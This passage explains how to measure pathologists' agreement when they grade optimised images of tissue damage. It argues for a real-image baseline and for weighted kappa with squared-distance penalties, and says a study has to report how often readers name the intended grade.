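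The results for tissues suggest that grades will be hard to tell apart in optimised images. Pathologists often confused optimised images of stroma and smooth muscle, which are different tissues, whereas neighbouring grades show the same body part with somewhat more or less damage. But experts also disagree about real images of neighbouring grades, so a study needs to measure agreement on both real and optimised images, as Gustav and colleagues did. A κ of 0.31 on optimised images would be a large drop if the same readers reached 0.75 on real scans, but a small one if they reached 0.38, the figure from one study of knee X-rays.

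Fleiss' κ is also a poor fit for grades because it treats every disagreement alike. If one reader chooses grade 1 for an image, it makes no difference to the result whether another chooses grade 2 or grade 4. A weighted κ takes the distance into account:

κ_w = 1 − D / D_E

Here D is the average penalty for the observed disagreements, and D_E is the average penalty expected by chance. The penalty is often the squared distance between the grades, so a disagreement of one step has a penalty of 1 and a disagreement of three steps has a penalty of 9.

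Readers could agree perfectly with one another even if the images did not represent their grades. If the optimisation overshoots, as in the five-grade example, every reader might assign grade 4 to all the images for grades 1 to 4. A study of grade images therefore has to report how often readers named the intended grade, for each grade.
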